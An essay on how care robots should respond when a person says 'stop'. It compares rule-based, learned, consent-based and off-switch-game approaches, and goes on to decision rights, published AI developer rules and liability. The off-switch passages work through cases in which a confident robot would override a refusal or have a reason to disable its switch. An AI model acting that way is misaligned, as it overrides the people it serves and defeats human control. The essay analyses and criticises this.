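The simplest top-down rule is to stop whenever the person asks and stay still until the person agrees to go on. The machine doesn't have to estimate anyone's capacity, motives or welfare, so it has fewer chances to make a mistake. An inspector can test the rule by saying "stop" a thousand times and counting the failures. A frightened person can also understand it before the machine lifts her for the first time.

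The rule of always stopping when asked fails when the machine applies it literally. The machine would leave the woman hanging between bed and wheelchair, and keep holding the man's elbow at the top of the stretch. Ramanayake and Nallur mention a harsher test, in which a bedridden person tells the robot to drop him from a balcony. He is asking the robot to stop holding him, so a robot that always stopped when asked would kill him.

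Designers can fix much of this by defining "stop" as moving to a safe state that the person accepts. The robot then returns the woman to bed and stops applying force to the man's elbow. But this definition doesn't help the woman in soiled sheets, because the robot satisfies it once it has let go of her and covered her. Designers need a second rule for whether the robot should then call someone, and how soon.

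### Autonomy first

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, wrote a decision rule for the home robot in the ACCOMPANY project. They list six values: autonomy (setting one's own goals and choosing the means), independence (acting on those choices without other people's help or permission), enablement (having the means to act), safety, privacy and social connectedness. When these conflict, autonomy takes priority unless following the person's choice would threaten major harm.

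To apply this ranking, a robot needs information about what the person asked for, whether they have capacity, and how badly they could be hurt. If they have capacity and the worst likely result is an injury they can tolerate, the robot complies. Sorell and Draper's example is an older person who would rather be bruised for a week than stay seated or use a walker. They suggest letting her switch off the robot's reminders to use the walker. They accept that a fall is more serious at 90 than at 45, but want a high threshold for overriding her choices, because a cautious safety rule could otherwise override almost all of them.

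They would have a robot refuse the request on the balcony even if the person is competent, because it normally can't tell whether he is. Ms B's hospital could not have given this reason, because psychiatrists had established that she had capacity. The cases also differ because a robot that won't drop a man is declining to do something to him, while a ventilator that keeps running after a woman refuses it is treating her against her will.

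The ranking is less convincing for rehabilitation. Sorell and Draper observe that physiotherapists coax and sometimes coerce patients, and ask whether a robot may do the same. They suggest the answer may depend on what the person agreed to when the robot arrived. Such an agreement could let a health service take back an unused device, but it can't authorize the robot to stretch the man's arm again after he says "stop", because he can withdraw permission to touch it regardless of what he signed.

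They also point out that people expect a servant to do as he is told but a carer to have her own ideas about what would help. The same robot may fetch the man's tea in the morning and stretch his elbow in the afternoon, and he needs to know that "stop" works equally well for both.

"Major harm" also has to be defined as something a sensor can detect. In one of Ramanayake and Nallur's test cases, a patient tells a monitoring robot not to follow her into the bathroom when she bathes or uses the toilet. Ramanayake and Nallur suggest that the robot could wait outside, then go in or alert a care worker if she takes longer than her usual time plus one standard deviation. If the length of her visits follows a bell curve, about 16% of ordinary visits would exceed that limit. At five visits a day, she would have a false alarm on most days. Waiting for two standard deviations would cut false alarms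 to about one every nine days, but would leave her on the floor longer if she fell. Ramanayake and Nallur warn that needless alerts can take care workers away from patients who need them more.

The larger gap is that Sorell and Draper wrote only for people with moderate physical disabilities and little cognitive impairment. Their ranking gives clear and mostly good answers for the lift and the stretch, but it doesn't cover the woman with dementia who pushes the washcloth away.

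### A learned balance of duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, combined duties chosen by people with software that learns how to balance them from cases on which ethicists agree. The duties are prima facie, meaning that each holds unless a weightier one overrides it. In a medical setting they include preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy.

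*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) describes a case in which a patient refuses a medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the machine must choose whether to notify an overseer. Notifying scores 0 for preventing harm, +1 for doing good and −2 for respecting autonomy. Not notifying scores 0, −1 and +2 on the same three measures. The ethicists judge that the machine should not notify the overseer.

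The software subtracts one set of scores from the other, which gives differences of 0, +2 and −4, where positive numbers favour notifying. It then looks for a list of conditions that fits all the ethicists' answers (Anderson and Anderson, 2015, *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*). Each condition sets a minimum difference for one or more duties, and one action is better than another if it meets every minimum in at least one condition.

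Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes how the pair put a principle of this kind into Nao, a small humanoid robot that brings people their medicine. An overseer, usually a doctor, enters when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could do and how long that harm would take to develop, as well as how much good the medicine could do and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot recalculates its duties as time passes and reminds the patient when reminding becomes better than staying silent. It emails the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or could lose considerable benefit.

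Suppose a patient refuses a tablet due at ten, and missing it would cause harm that rises steadily to a score of 2 over four hours. If the robot alerts the doctor at a score of 1, it sends an email at noon. If the doctor had entered eight hours instead of four, it would send the email at two o'clock. For a tablet that only makes the patient a little more comfortable, it would send nothing. The doctor's numbers therefore determine whether and when the robot reports a refusal. The patient's reasons make no difference, because none of these inputs includes information such as whether yesterday's tablet made him vomit.

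Anderson and Anderson imagine a more capable robot, EthEl, in an assisted-living home. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later, and EthEl accepts this because little is at stake. By the second reminder, he will soon be in considerable pain if he doesn't take it. When he ignores EthEl again, it explains the problem and then tells a nurse. This is a sensible way to handle a refused tablet without touching the resident.

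The wording of the principle matters more than this mild example suggests. Hooker and Kim quote a soft paternalist version, in which a health worker should challenge a refusal only if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would also cause harm or a severe loss of benefit. Scientific American's version omits the first condition, and its patient is a competent adult, so the robot may challenge an informed refusal for his own good. The intrusion is limited because "challenge" means only reminding him or telling the doctor. If a designer applied the same principle to a washing robot and let "challenge" include another minute of washing, the result would be hard paternalism.

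To test the method, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions to five ethicists and compared their answers with the software's. The ethicists agreed with the software in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. One of the five worked on the project and agreed every time; without that ethicist, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85%. Sixty percent of the questions came from cases the software had learned from. The ethicists disagreed with the software most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment, which is also the subject closest to a stop request. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have no consensus, so by their own standard this method is poorly suited to deciding whether to override a stop request. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes the approach running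 on a simulated and a real robot.

Hooker and Kim object that ethicists' intuitions are unreliable, and that a machine can't always abstain, since doing nothing is also a choice. They also object to treating autonomy as a number. In their example, a company could please 10,000 shareholders by sending an innocent manager to prison. They argue that to protect her, the software would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, but would score the same violation at −2 if there were only one shareholder. The example is slightly unfair, because the learned principle compares duties with minimum values instead of adding them up. One of its conditions could make a large loss of autonomy decisive regardless of the benefits, but the software would learn that condition only if somebody gave it cases that required it.

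Hooker and Kim's own rule for the medicine relies on informed consent. In their view, telling the overseer doesn't violate the patient's autonomy unless it stops him from doing something he plans to do, for example because the home then takes away his privileges. In that case, the machine may tell the overseer only if the patient agreed to this beforehand, understood it, and had a realistic alternative. This is a better basis for an alert than an ethicist's score, though they don't consider a patient who agreed on arrival and now says, "Don't tell my doctor."

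*Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues) draws cases from several moral theories because there is no agreed one. This avoids depending on a single theory, but the robot still needs a way to choose when the theories disagree about the man who says "stop" during his ninth stretch.

### Consent as the rule

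Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions are the Norm*, take a different starting point. They think a robot should keep track of whether it has permission for what it is doing, and they borrow five forms of consent from legal scholarship:

- Actual consent is a person's real willingness.
- Apparent consent exists when someone reasonably but wrongly believes the person is willing, like a nurse taking the blood pressure of a patient who, unknown to her, hates being touched.
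- Presumed consent covers people who would agree if there were time to ask, such as a child someone pushes out of the path of a car.
- Constructive consent can apply despite open objections, on the ground that a reasonable person would agree. A police officer may keep a driver at the scene of an accident this way.
- Reluctant consent is permission without enthusiasm, like that of a taxi passenger who says nothing while the driver takes a route with painful memories.

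The robot responds to cues that grant, deny, withhold or revoke consent, or attach conditions to it. "Not yet" withholds consent for now, and the man with the stiff elbow means something close to that when he wants to get his breath. Phyllis Privette attached a condition when she refused to be put to sleep before Dr Hall arrived. For each cue, the robot works out which act the person means, checks whether any form of consent still covers that act, and then continues, waits, changes something or stops.

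Sarathy and colleagues add that a robot's control system needs a built-in way to suppress even automatic movements when a person's consent changes. Miller and colleagues' lifting controller would fail this requirement because it holds tighter when pushed.

A clear "stop" rules out most of the five forms of consent. Actual consent has ended. Apparent consent has ended too, because the robot now knows the person objects, and it can't presume consent that the person has just refused. Only constructive consent remains, and it should cover very little. Any reasonable person in the woman's position would accept being set down, so the robot may handle her to do that. It may not take her to the chair on the grounds that reasonable people like sitting up.

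The account explains what "stop" means better than it explains what to do when consent was never possible. The law that Sarathy and colleagues draw on doesn't recognise consent from people without capacity, so the woman with dementia may have given no valid permission for her wash, even on the mornings when she smiles. Her carers would have to rely on presumed or constructive consent every day, although the paper describes presumed consent as typical of emergencies and constructive consent as rare. The paper also leaves open whether a robot should ever presume consent, and whether it should act on a cue at once or ask for confirmation. When the cue is "stop", the robot should do both, first releasing any force and then asking.

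### "Stop" as information

Computer scientists have also studied stop requests as a source of information. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot built to serve a person's interests would let that person switch it off. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for her to allow or forbid it. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) spells out, waiting is attractive on the assumption that the person knows what the act is worth to her and the robot doesn't.

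Suppose a robot estimates that continuing a wash has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Stopping is worth 0. If the robot simply continues, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

Now suppose it defers to someone who makes the wrong choice at rate *e*. When continuing would be good, she allows it with probability 1 − *e*. When it would be bad, she mistakenly allows it with probability *e*. Deferring is therefore worth

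0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

If she never errs, deferring is worth 6, compared with 0 for stopping at once and −2 for carrying on. Deferring remains the best option as long as her error rate, *e*, is below 6/14, or about 0.43. It is worthwhile even if she is wrong four times in ten, because the robot is so unsure.

Suppose instead that the robot is 90% sure the wash is good for her. Continuing is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring is worth 9 × (1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 9 − 11*e*, which is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 0.18. At 99% confidence, the limit falls to about 0.02.

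The same limit applies once she has spoken. If the 90%-confident robot assumes she is wrong 10% of the time and she says "stop", the chance that the wash is good for her falls from 90% to 50%. Continuing is then worth −5, so the robot stops. If it assumes she is wrong 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 79% and continuing is still worth about 3.8, so a robot that maximised expected value would keep washing her.

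Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version. If the person always chooses correctly, she allows the act exactly when it is good for her, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the act would be good or bad for her. They also model a person who errs less often when more is at stake. She might wrongly forbid a wash worth +10 27% of the time, but wrongly allow one worth −20 only 12% of the time. The less certain robot would still defer to her, but the confident one would not.

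They accept that some people should not have the switch. For example, they say it would be irresponsible to give a toddler a big red button in a self-driving car taking the child to preschool. They add that this argument depends on the person's limited reasoning and clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

That distinction is hard to preserve in practice. Suppose a man with slurred speech judges correctly 95% of the time, but the robot mistakes his yes for a no, or the reverse, one time in five. The robot's decision software then receives wrong answers 23% of the time, which is above the confident robot's limit of 18%. The robot would override him because it often mishears him, even though his judgement is excellent.

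The main objection to using the game as a rule for care is that a confident machine defers least to the people it considers least reliable, and both the confidence and the reliability are its own estimates. The people it rates lowest will often have dementia, unclear speech or a history of refusing things, and few of them can physically resist a robot. If its confidence is misplaced, the harm is considerable. Suppose the true odds that continuing helps are 60 to 40, the robot assumes 90 to 10, and the person errs 20% of the time. The robot continues, at an expected value of −2, when deferring to her would have been worth 3.2.

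Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They warn that an overconfident machine will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also note that the person's choice is the only source of information in their game. A robot that could learn about the person's welfare in other ways might have a reason to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. A care robot with a camera and a medical file has many other sources of information.

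### Evidence and authority

The game treats a stop request as evidence of what is good for the person. The request can also be an exercise of her authority over her own body, which settles whether the care continues. Both views usually lead to the same response, since people generally object to things that are bad for them. They lead to different responses when the machine is sure that continuing would help.

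If a robot treats "stop" only as evidence about the person's welfare, it can disregard the request once it is certain what is best for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that if a robot knows the exact value of an action and expects the person to choose badly, "it should take steps to prevent that suboptimality." This is correct if the only goal is to maximise her welfare, but a lifting robot that followed this rule would be practising hard paternalism. A woman who knows about pressure sores and wants to go back to bed may well be making a mistake, but even a robot that could prove it would have no right to carry her to the chair.

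A defender of the game can reply that carrying her against her will is itself a harm to her, which the calculation should include. But a large enough benefit would still outweigh that harm, as it did in the formula for interpreting a protest.

A robot that treats a refusal as authoritative still needs evidence to judge whether a sound was a refusal, to notice signs of confusion, and to tell the woman what may happen if she stays in bed. It can also treat a stop request as binding for the current lift and as evidence about the next. If she says "stop" every morning just as her left hip leaves the mattress, the robot should lower her back onto the bed each time, and someone should examine her hip.

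When a person lacks capacity, her "stop" may not settle whether she is washed that day, but this doesn't give the robot authority to overrule her. Under English law, people acting in her best interests make the decision, and they have to consider her protest as evidence of her wishes and feelings. Until one of them decides, a push from her should still be enough to make the robot let go.

### The lift, the stretch and the wash

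The table applies each rule to the three cases. The woman in the lift and the man with the stiff elbow have capacity and understand the risks, while the woman being washed has advanced dementia. For the off-switch game, the robot assigns a 90% chance that continuing is worth +10 and a 10% chance that it is worth −20. It assumes an error rate of 10% for the woman in the lift, 25% for the man because he is in pain, and 40% for the woman with dementia.

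| Rule | "Stop" halfway through the lift | "Stop" during the ninth stretch | A push during the wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop, taken literally | Leaves her in mid-air | Holds his elbow where it hurts | Leaves her wet and soiled |
| Always stop, ending in a safe state | Takes her back to bed | Takes the force off and ends the session | Covers her but calls nobody |
| Autonomy first | Takes her back to bed, since a possible sore is not yet major harm | Ends the session, unless an agreement made at installation allows pressure | Gives no answer, because it assumes capacity |
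| Learned balance of duties, limited to reminders and alerts | Takes her back, offers the chair later and tells a nurse if harm becomes likely | Ends the session and reminds him as the risk of stiffness grows | Stops, offers again and alerts a nurse before her skin breaks |
| Consent | Ends the transfer and handles her only to set her down | Ends the session, though "not yet" would only pause it | Finds no valid consent, and falls back on what she or a reasonable person would accept |
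| Off-switch game | Takes her back to bed | Carries on | Carries on |

Most of the rules handle the lift case well if stopping includes setting her down. In the stretching case, the robot following the game overrides a competent man only because a designer assumed that pain makes people unreliable. If the designer had set the error rate at 15%, the robot would have stopped, so the man's right to end the session would depend on a setting he has never seen.

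The rules differ most on the wash. The balance of duties gives the best answer there, but only because it limits the robot to speaking and sending messages. Its timing would be useful combined with the consent rule. The robot would use the person's words and movements to decide whether to touch her, and the estimate of harm to decide how soon to call a nurse.

### Whether a machine should stop more readily than a person

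A human carer who is unsure whether a person means "stop" sometimes finishes rinsing before asking. There are good reasons to hold a robot to a stricter standard.

Software repeats its mistakes. Suppose 10,000 robots each hear one stop request a day, and a faulty update makes them ignore one in 200. They will override 50 people every day until someone notices. A carer with the same error rate who hears five requests a day makes one such mistake every 40 days, and a colleague may be in the room. The robots' mistakes will also tend to affect the same kind of people, such as those whose speech is least clear.

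A robot is also worse than a human carer at judging the situation, because it often can't tell a refusal from a cry of pain and has no reliable way to assess capacity. Holding someone accountable is harder too. If a carer ignores a request to stop, a relative can ask her why and report her if the answer is poor, but if a robot carries on, there may be no person who heard the request and decided to ignore it. Many people seem to share this unease, as they judged a robot more harshly than a nurse in the surveys about forcing medicine on a patient. Pausing may also be easier for a robot, since it doesn't tire and may have nobody else to wash.

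The opposing argument is that stopping can also be neglect. A human carer who stops can chat for a minute, notice that the water is cold, and try again, but a robot may just stand there. Sarathy and colleagues insist that robots must not become bystanders in critical situations. A person may go unfed or unwashed because a machine accepted the first "no" and recorded "care refused", and twenty such entries in a row would look like respect for the person's wishes. Manufacturers may even prefer a robot that gives up this easily, because ignoring a request is more obvious grounds for a lawsuit than missing a wash.

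Software repeats a mistaken stop just as reliably. If the faulty update made the robots abandon one wash in 200 for no reason, 50 people a day would stay dirty. Because software repeats both kinds of mistake, developers should test carefully for robots that stop when they shouldn't as well as robots that continue when they shouldn't. The risk of repetition doesn't by itself favour stopping.

Someone can usually put a needless stop right, for example by restarting a wash ten minutes later, but nobody can undo ten minutes of being held down. A robot's poor judgement and weak accountability also favour stopping, because they are reasons to pass the decision to a human, which the robot can't do while it carries on. A robot should therefore stop sooner than a human carer would, but it shouldn't abandon the care any sooner. It should stay nearby, find out what was wrong, offer again when something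 has changed, and call for help before the delay does damage.

Having a robot stop at any doubtful sound and call a carer works only if somebody answers the call. In a care home, a carer down the corridor can finish the wash. In a flat where nobody is due until Monday, the same setting could leave a woman in soiled sheets all weekend, and whoever left her with only a robot would be at fault.

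## Who gets to decide

If a woman refuses a wash from her care robot and spends the weekend in soiled sheets because nobody answers its calls, the fault may lie in any of three decisions. Months earlier, someone set a policy for what the robot would do if she refused and whom it would call. On Friday night, someone should have judged whether she could wait. On Monday, someone has to review what went wrong and correct it.

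These decisions are easy to conflate. A manufacturer that requires near-certainty before its robot treats a sound as "stop" has already decided how the robot will respond to thousands of protests that the manufacturer hasn't heard. A care home manager who writes the rule, answers the robot's calls and checks the records is unlikely to discover that the rule is bad. In the Dutch euthanasia case, the review committee had neither written Mrs Cornel's directive nor acted on it, so it was free to criticise both the wording and Arends's failure to pause.

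Setting a policy can take weeks, and the person receiving care should decide as much of it as she can while she has capacity. A judgment while she is being washed has to come within seconds, so often only she can make it. Review also takes time, and should go to someone who neither wrote the policy nor applied it.

### What each party may decide

| Who | What they may decide | Authority | Speed | Conflict of interest |
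|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Any refusal while she has capacity, and instructions for later | Her right over her own body | Seconds | May give in, or hide problems, for fear of losing her home or her help |
| Proxy | Care while she lacks capacity, within the limits of the appointment | Power of attorney or court order | Minutes to hours | May inherit from her, pay for her care or have to provide it |
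| Family without legal powers | What help they give; otherwise they only advise | Their knowledge of her | Minutes to hours | The same as a proxy's |
| Clinicians | Which treatments to offer, and limits such as how long a wash can wait | Professional role and duty of care | Minutes by phone, days for a visit | Workload, fear of complaints, faith in the treatment |
| Care provider | Staffing, and which of the robot's functions to use | Contract and duty of care | Minutes, if someone is on call | Saves money when a robot replaces staff |
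| Manufacturer | Force limits, how stops work, which settings customers can change | Control of the design, within safety law | Instantly through software, months for a redesign | Often sells to providers, not to residents |
| Court | Disputes about capacity and best interests | Statute | Hours in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | No stake, but depends on what the parties tell it |

In England, an attorney's authority over personal care begins only when the person lacks capacity for the decision in question. A daughter's power of attorney doesn't let her overrule a mother who can still decide about a shower, so a robot would be wrong to start taking the daughter's orders as soon as she uploaded the document. Being next of kin gives a relative no power to consent on the mother's behalf. Even a proxy with authority can't waive the legal limits on restraint.

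Stopping a robot caregiver should take less authority than letting it continue. Anyone in the room, including a grandson or a cleaner, should be able to make it halt in a safe state, because they may have noticed something it missed. But they shouldn't be able to cancel a woman's wash, or a relative who dislikes the robot could leave her dirty by saying "stop" every morning. The decision to cancel belongs to her, or to whoever lawfully decides for her if she can't.

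### Families and their interests

Relatives often know the person best, but they also have the most to gain or lose. Jenkins and Draper examined this in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* (2015), using the ACCOMPANY focus groups, which discussed Louis and his falls. Louis also plays online poker through the robot, and his family wants to reprogram it to stop him. His daughters-in-law have taken away his walking sticks to make him use a frame.

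Some paid carers suspected that relatives who curb an old man's gambling may be protecting their inheritance. Some older participants were more forgiving, because the children would have to deal with the consequences if he lost his house. Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers' interests count, and can outweigh a trivial interest such as gambling for fun. That is reasonable when the dispute is about what relatives must do or pay for, but not when it is about touching the person. Louis's sons may refuse to cover his debts, but being tired out by his falls doesn't entitle them to have a robot hold him in his chair.

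Several participants also preferred that Louis's sons make decisions rather than his daughters-in-law, even though the daughters-in-law did much of the caring. English law gives neither group any authority over him. Participants mostly wanted the family to consult a doctor about the walking sticks. A doctor can say whether the sticks are safe, but Louis decides whether to use them, because nothing in the story suggests that he lacks capacity.

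A robot that monitors an older person can also monitor their carers. A Dutch carer disliked the idea that someone could program a machine "to turn against me". That concern is reasonable, but when a carer ignores an older person or handles them roughly, there may be no other witness. Participants also worried about robots reporting on older people. One paid carer in the UK suggested that the nurse and the older person read the robot's printout together, which would feel less invasive than having the robot announce that the older person had ignored it three times.

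Jenkins and Draper point out that if users can customise a robot, a domineering relative may take control of it, but if they can't, it will suit few people. Designers could partly avoid this dilemma by restricting some settings more than others. A relative might be free to make the robot quieter or gentler, but need the person's agreement, or her proxy's if she can't decide, to make it watch her more closely or remind her more often. Nobody should be able to set the robot to ignore "stop".

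### Whether the owner decides

A care robot may belong to the person it looks after, a hospital, or a worried son. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, polled readers of Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) on whether ownership should affect whom the robot obeys. One question concerned Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who tells her robot to fetch a drink against her doctor's advice. Another concerned Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old man who asks for junk food after a stroke.

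*Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (Robohub, 2015) reports the results from 325 responses. In both cases, more than three-quarters of respondents thought the robot should comply at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Of those who thought the robot should always obey a patient who owned it, almost half thought it should never obey one who didn't. Yet when the organisers asked directly whether ownership should matter, respondents split evenly. Many of them seem to have been influenced by ownership without accepting it as a principle, though readers of a robotics website who choose to vote are not a cross-section of the public.

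Ownership matters somewhat in Emma's and Jack's cases because they are asking for a service. A hospital may decline to let its robot fetch whisky, just as it may decline to stock whisky. But a woman who tells a robot to stop washing her is asking it to leave her body alone, and paying for the robot doesn't entitle its owner to consent for her. Similarly, a son who buys his mother a hairbrush may not brush her hair while she protests. The robot should stop when she tells it to, even if it belongs to her landlord.

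The owner still has a lot of control. The son may know the password, choose the settings and be able to cancel the subscription, so his mother should be able to see who changed what. One respondent suggested that the patient and the doctor go through the programming together, which is better than letting the owner or the doctor decide everything. Another wanted the robot to refuse once or twice and then obey. That might be acceptable when Emma asks for a drink, but a robot that treated "stop" the same way would hold someone against her will until she had asked two or three times.

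### How much say a patient has in practice

A patient can consent to a robot and still decide very little about how it treats her. Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) watched a robot called Nyam feed yogurt to nine patients, aged 52 to 86, in a Barcelona hospital for geriatric and palliative care. All had severe difficulty moving their upper bodies. Each used the robot for five snacks. In one version, the patient pressed a button for each step: filling the spoon, bringing it to the mouth and sending it back. Two other versions used a camera to follow the patient's face.

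Patients could end the snack early, and some did when they grew tired. They had little say in anything else. One man asked for custard but got fat-free yogurt because custard ran off the spoon. Setting up the robot took about 20 minutes a day, and sometimes 45. Occasionally more than seven people were waiting in a small shared room during the setup. The patient could negotiate only whether to be in bed or sitting up.

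Even so, the patients were enthusiastic and said the robot supported their autonomy. Vallès-Peris and colleagues explain this through relational autonomy, the view that people direct their lives with the help of those they depend on. The robot attracted visitors, video calls from relatives and attention from staff. An 86-year-old woman said she would like to keep eating with it, "with all these people". The researchers accept that the patients may have been pleased simply to take part in a study.

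Relational autonomy describes life well for someone who can't lift a spoon and needs reliable helpers more than independence. But these patients felt well looked after much more than they had a say. The hospital also excluded people with dementia or delirium. A roboticist and a nursing assistant attended every meal and could have responded to a refusal, so the study can't show what would happen if a patient refused while alone with the robot. If a hospital used these results to justify withdrawing the nursing assistant, it would be taking away part of what the patients liked.

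### The rules AI developers publish

When a care robot's conversation and planning run on a general-purpose AI model, the model's developer also sets some of the policy. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to shape the behaviour of its Claude models, names three parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to, in rough order of trust: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude), and users (the people who talk to it). Anthropic wants Claude to respect users' right to decide matters "within their own life and purview" and to care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic. It admits that how much latitude to give users is a difficult question.

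When an operator and a user want different things, Claude should usually follow the operator, including when the operator limits what Claude does for users. It should not do so if that means actively harming users, deceiving them against their interests or keeping them from help they urgently need. Whatever the operator says, Claude should by default direct users to emergency services when a life is at risk and never manipulate them with threats or false urgency. A care home could therefore restrict a Claude-based robot to washing and meals, but it couldn't properly tell the robot to keep washing a resident who says "stop" or to frighten her into agreeing.

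This protection depends on whether the resident counts as a user. Anthropic assigns roles by what people do in the conversation, so a woman who talks to the robot probably qualifies even though the care home pays for it. If a carer gives the orders on a tablet and the robot only overhears the woman, she may be a "non-principal", someone whose wellbeing Claude should care about but on whose behalf it doesn't act. Anthropic's example is the other party in a negotiation, to whom Claude should be honest and considerate without representing their interests, but this is a poor model for a woman whom the robot is undressing.

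Anthropic also tells Claude to treat instructions that arrive through documents or software tools as information, not as commands. If a speech recogniser passed the woman's "stop" to the model as a line of text, the model might treat it only as evidence of what she wants. The off-switch game has the same weakness. Anthropic's guidance on operators and users has no specific rule for a person whose body the machine is handling but who isn't giving it orders.

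Another passage in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* suits software better than robots. Anthropic wants Claude to comply when the company asks it to pause, partly because doing nothing is rarely harmful. That isn't true of a robot holding a woman in its arms. The company may not intend these rules for such a machine, since its online introduction explains that the document was written for its mainline models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

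OpenAI published a new version of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, and described the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on what a model should do when it predicts that someone will regret a choice. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This is close to the right rule for the man with the stiff elbow, because his likely regret next month does not count as consent today.

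Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists care as one of the new Model Spec's five values and says it includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect. That would cover a resident who isn't the user. But OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes ranking instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The resident could therefore be someone the model should treat with care but whose request to stop has no place in that ranking.

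Both companies could fix this by adding a rule that anyone a machine is touching may tell it to stop, even if that person is not its user. Anthropic already draws a similar distinction for Claude, which may follow an unverified request to be more cautious but should be wary of one to unlock new behaviour.

### Who is liable

Nobody can sue a robot, so liability falls on the people and companies involved with it. The battery cases were all about human clinicians, so applying their principles to robots takes some guesswork.

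If a woman with capacity understood the risk of a pressure sore when she told the robot to stop, and it put her safely back to bed, normally no one is liable for the sore, because it was right to respect her refusal. If the robot stopped by dropping her, the manufacturer is the obvious defendant. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under it, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

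If the robot stopped safely and called for help that never came, the woman's claim is mainly against the care provider, for negligence. The provider took on her care, could foresee that she might refuse a wash, and had nobody available to respond. A nurse who wrote that the wash could wait twelve hours, when the woman's skin was already broken, might share the blame.

A robot that continues after a valid refusal is doing something that would be battery if a human did it. A carer who hears "stop" and lets the robot carry on is in the weakest legal position, because touching someone with an object can be battery and she is using the robot much as she might use a sponge on a stick. Her employer will usually be liable too, because employers are liable for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work. A son who had set the robot to ignore his mother's refusals would be in a similar position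 to the carer, even if he was asleep at home.

If no one was present and no one had tampered with the robot, battery is much harder to prove. The woman could argue that a manufacturer that programmed its robots to work through refusals intended what happened to her. American courts sometimes treat a result as intended if the defendant was substantially certain it would occur, but they are reluctant to do so when a company knew only that some unidentified person would be affected. She could sue for negligence or a defective product instead, but those claims generally require an injury. If the robot washed her gently against her will, she may have no injury and might not recover damages from anyone.

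Legislators could close this gap by making the provider liable for what its robot does after a refusal, as if an employee had done it. The provider could then recover the money from the manufacturer if the software was at fault. Providers would also have to face equally serious consequences for calls that nobody answers, so that they don't respond to this liability by setting their robots to give up at the first "no".

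### A refusal at ten past two in the morning

Consider an 84-year-old woman with moderate dementia who lives alone. A robot turns her in bed every few hours to keep a pressure sore on her hip healing. Her daughter lives 40 minutes away and is her attorney for health and care. Before the robot arrived, the woman, her daughter, a nurse and the care provider agreed on a plan. The nurse wrote that a turn could be up to 90 minutes late. The provider promised to keep someone on its night line who could get to the woman's home within 40 minutes.

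At 2:10 the robot starts to roll her over. She says "No, get off" and pushes its arm. It lowers her onto her back, withdraws its arms and turns on a dim light. "I've stopped," it says. "Does anything hurt?" She tells it to go away, so it moves to the doorway, where it can still hear her.

At 2:11 the robot rings the provider's night line. If nobody answers within five minutes, it tries the on-call nurse for five minutes and then the daughter. The daughter is last because the provider is paying someone to be awake, and a daughter who is woken three times a week may begin to wish that the robot would override refusals.

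The nurse's limit runs out at 3:40. If the journey takes 40 minutes and turning her takes ten, someone has to leave by 2:50. One round of calls takes until 2:26 and a second until 2:41, which leaves nine minutes to spare. If the robot had waited half an hour in case she changed her mind, it would have reached the daughter too late. If each of the three people answers 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three will miss a round about 3% of the time, or once or twice a year at one refusal a week. The real figure is probably higher, since people tend to be asleep at the same time.

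Until someone answers, the robot can talk to her if she wants company. It can offer again to turn her if something changes, such as her mood. It shouldn't wait for her to fall asleep and then turn her, because that would get around her refusal. If she has trouble breathing or becomes hard to wake, it calls an ambulance immediately instead of working through the list.

The night carer picks up at 2:13. The robot tells him what she said and did, and he speaks to her through its loudspeaker. She had woken in the dark and thought a burglar had hold of her. He can calm her and ask whether she would let the robot try again with the light on. If she still refuses, he can go to her, or ask the nurse whether the turn could wait until morning. If he and the nurse disagree with the daughter, the daughter decides as attorney, as long as she acts in her mother's best interests. None of them should be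 able to make the robot turn her remotely while she resists, because they can't feel how hard she is pushing and might not release her in time.

The robot's record should let a stranger reconstruct what happened. It should include her exact words, how far the robot had turned her, how hard it was pressing, and how many seconds it took to let go. It should also show each call, who answered, what they decided and why, and the state of her hip at the next check. If the software estimated that she was confused, the record should label this as an estimate. Reviewers don't need video of her bedroom. If she agrees beforehand, the robot could save a few seconds of sound from each protest so that reviewers can check whether it heard her correctly. She and her daughter should be able to read the record, and neither the provider nor the manufacturer should be able to edit it.

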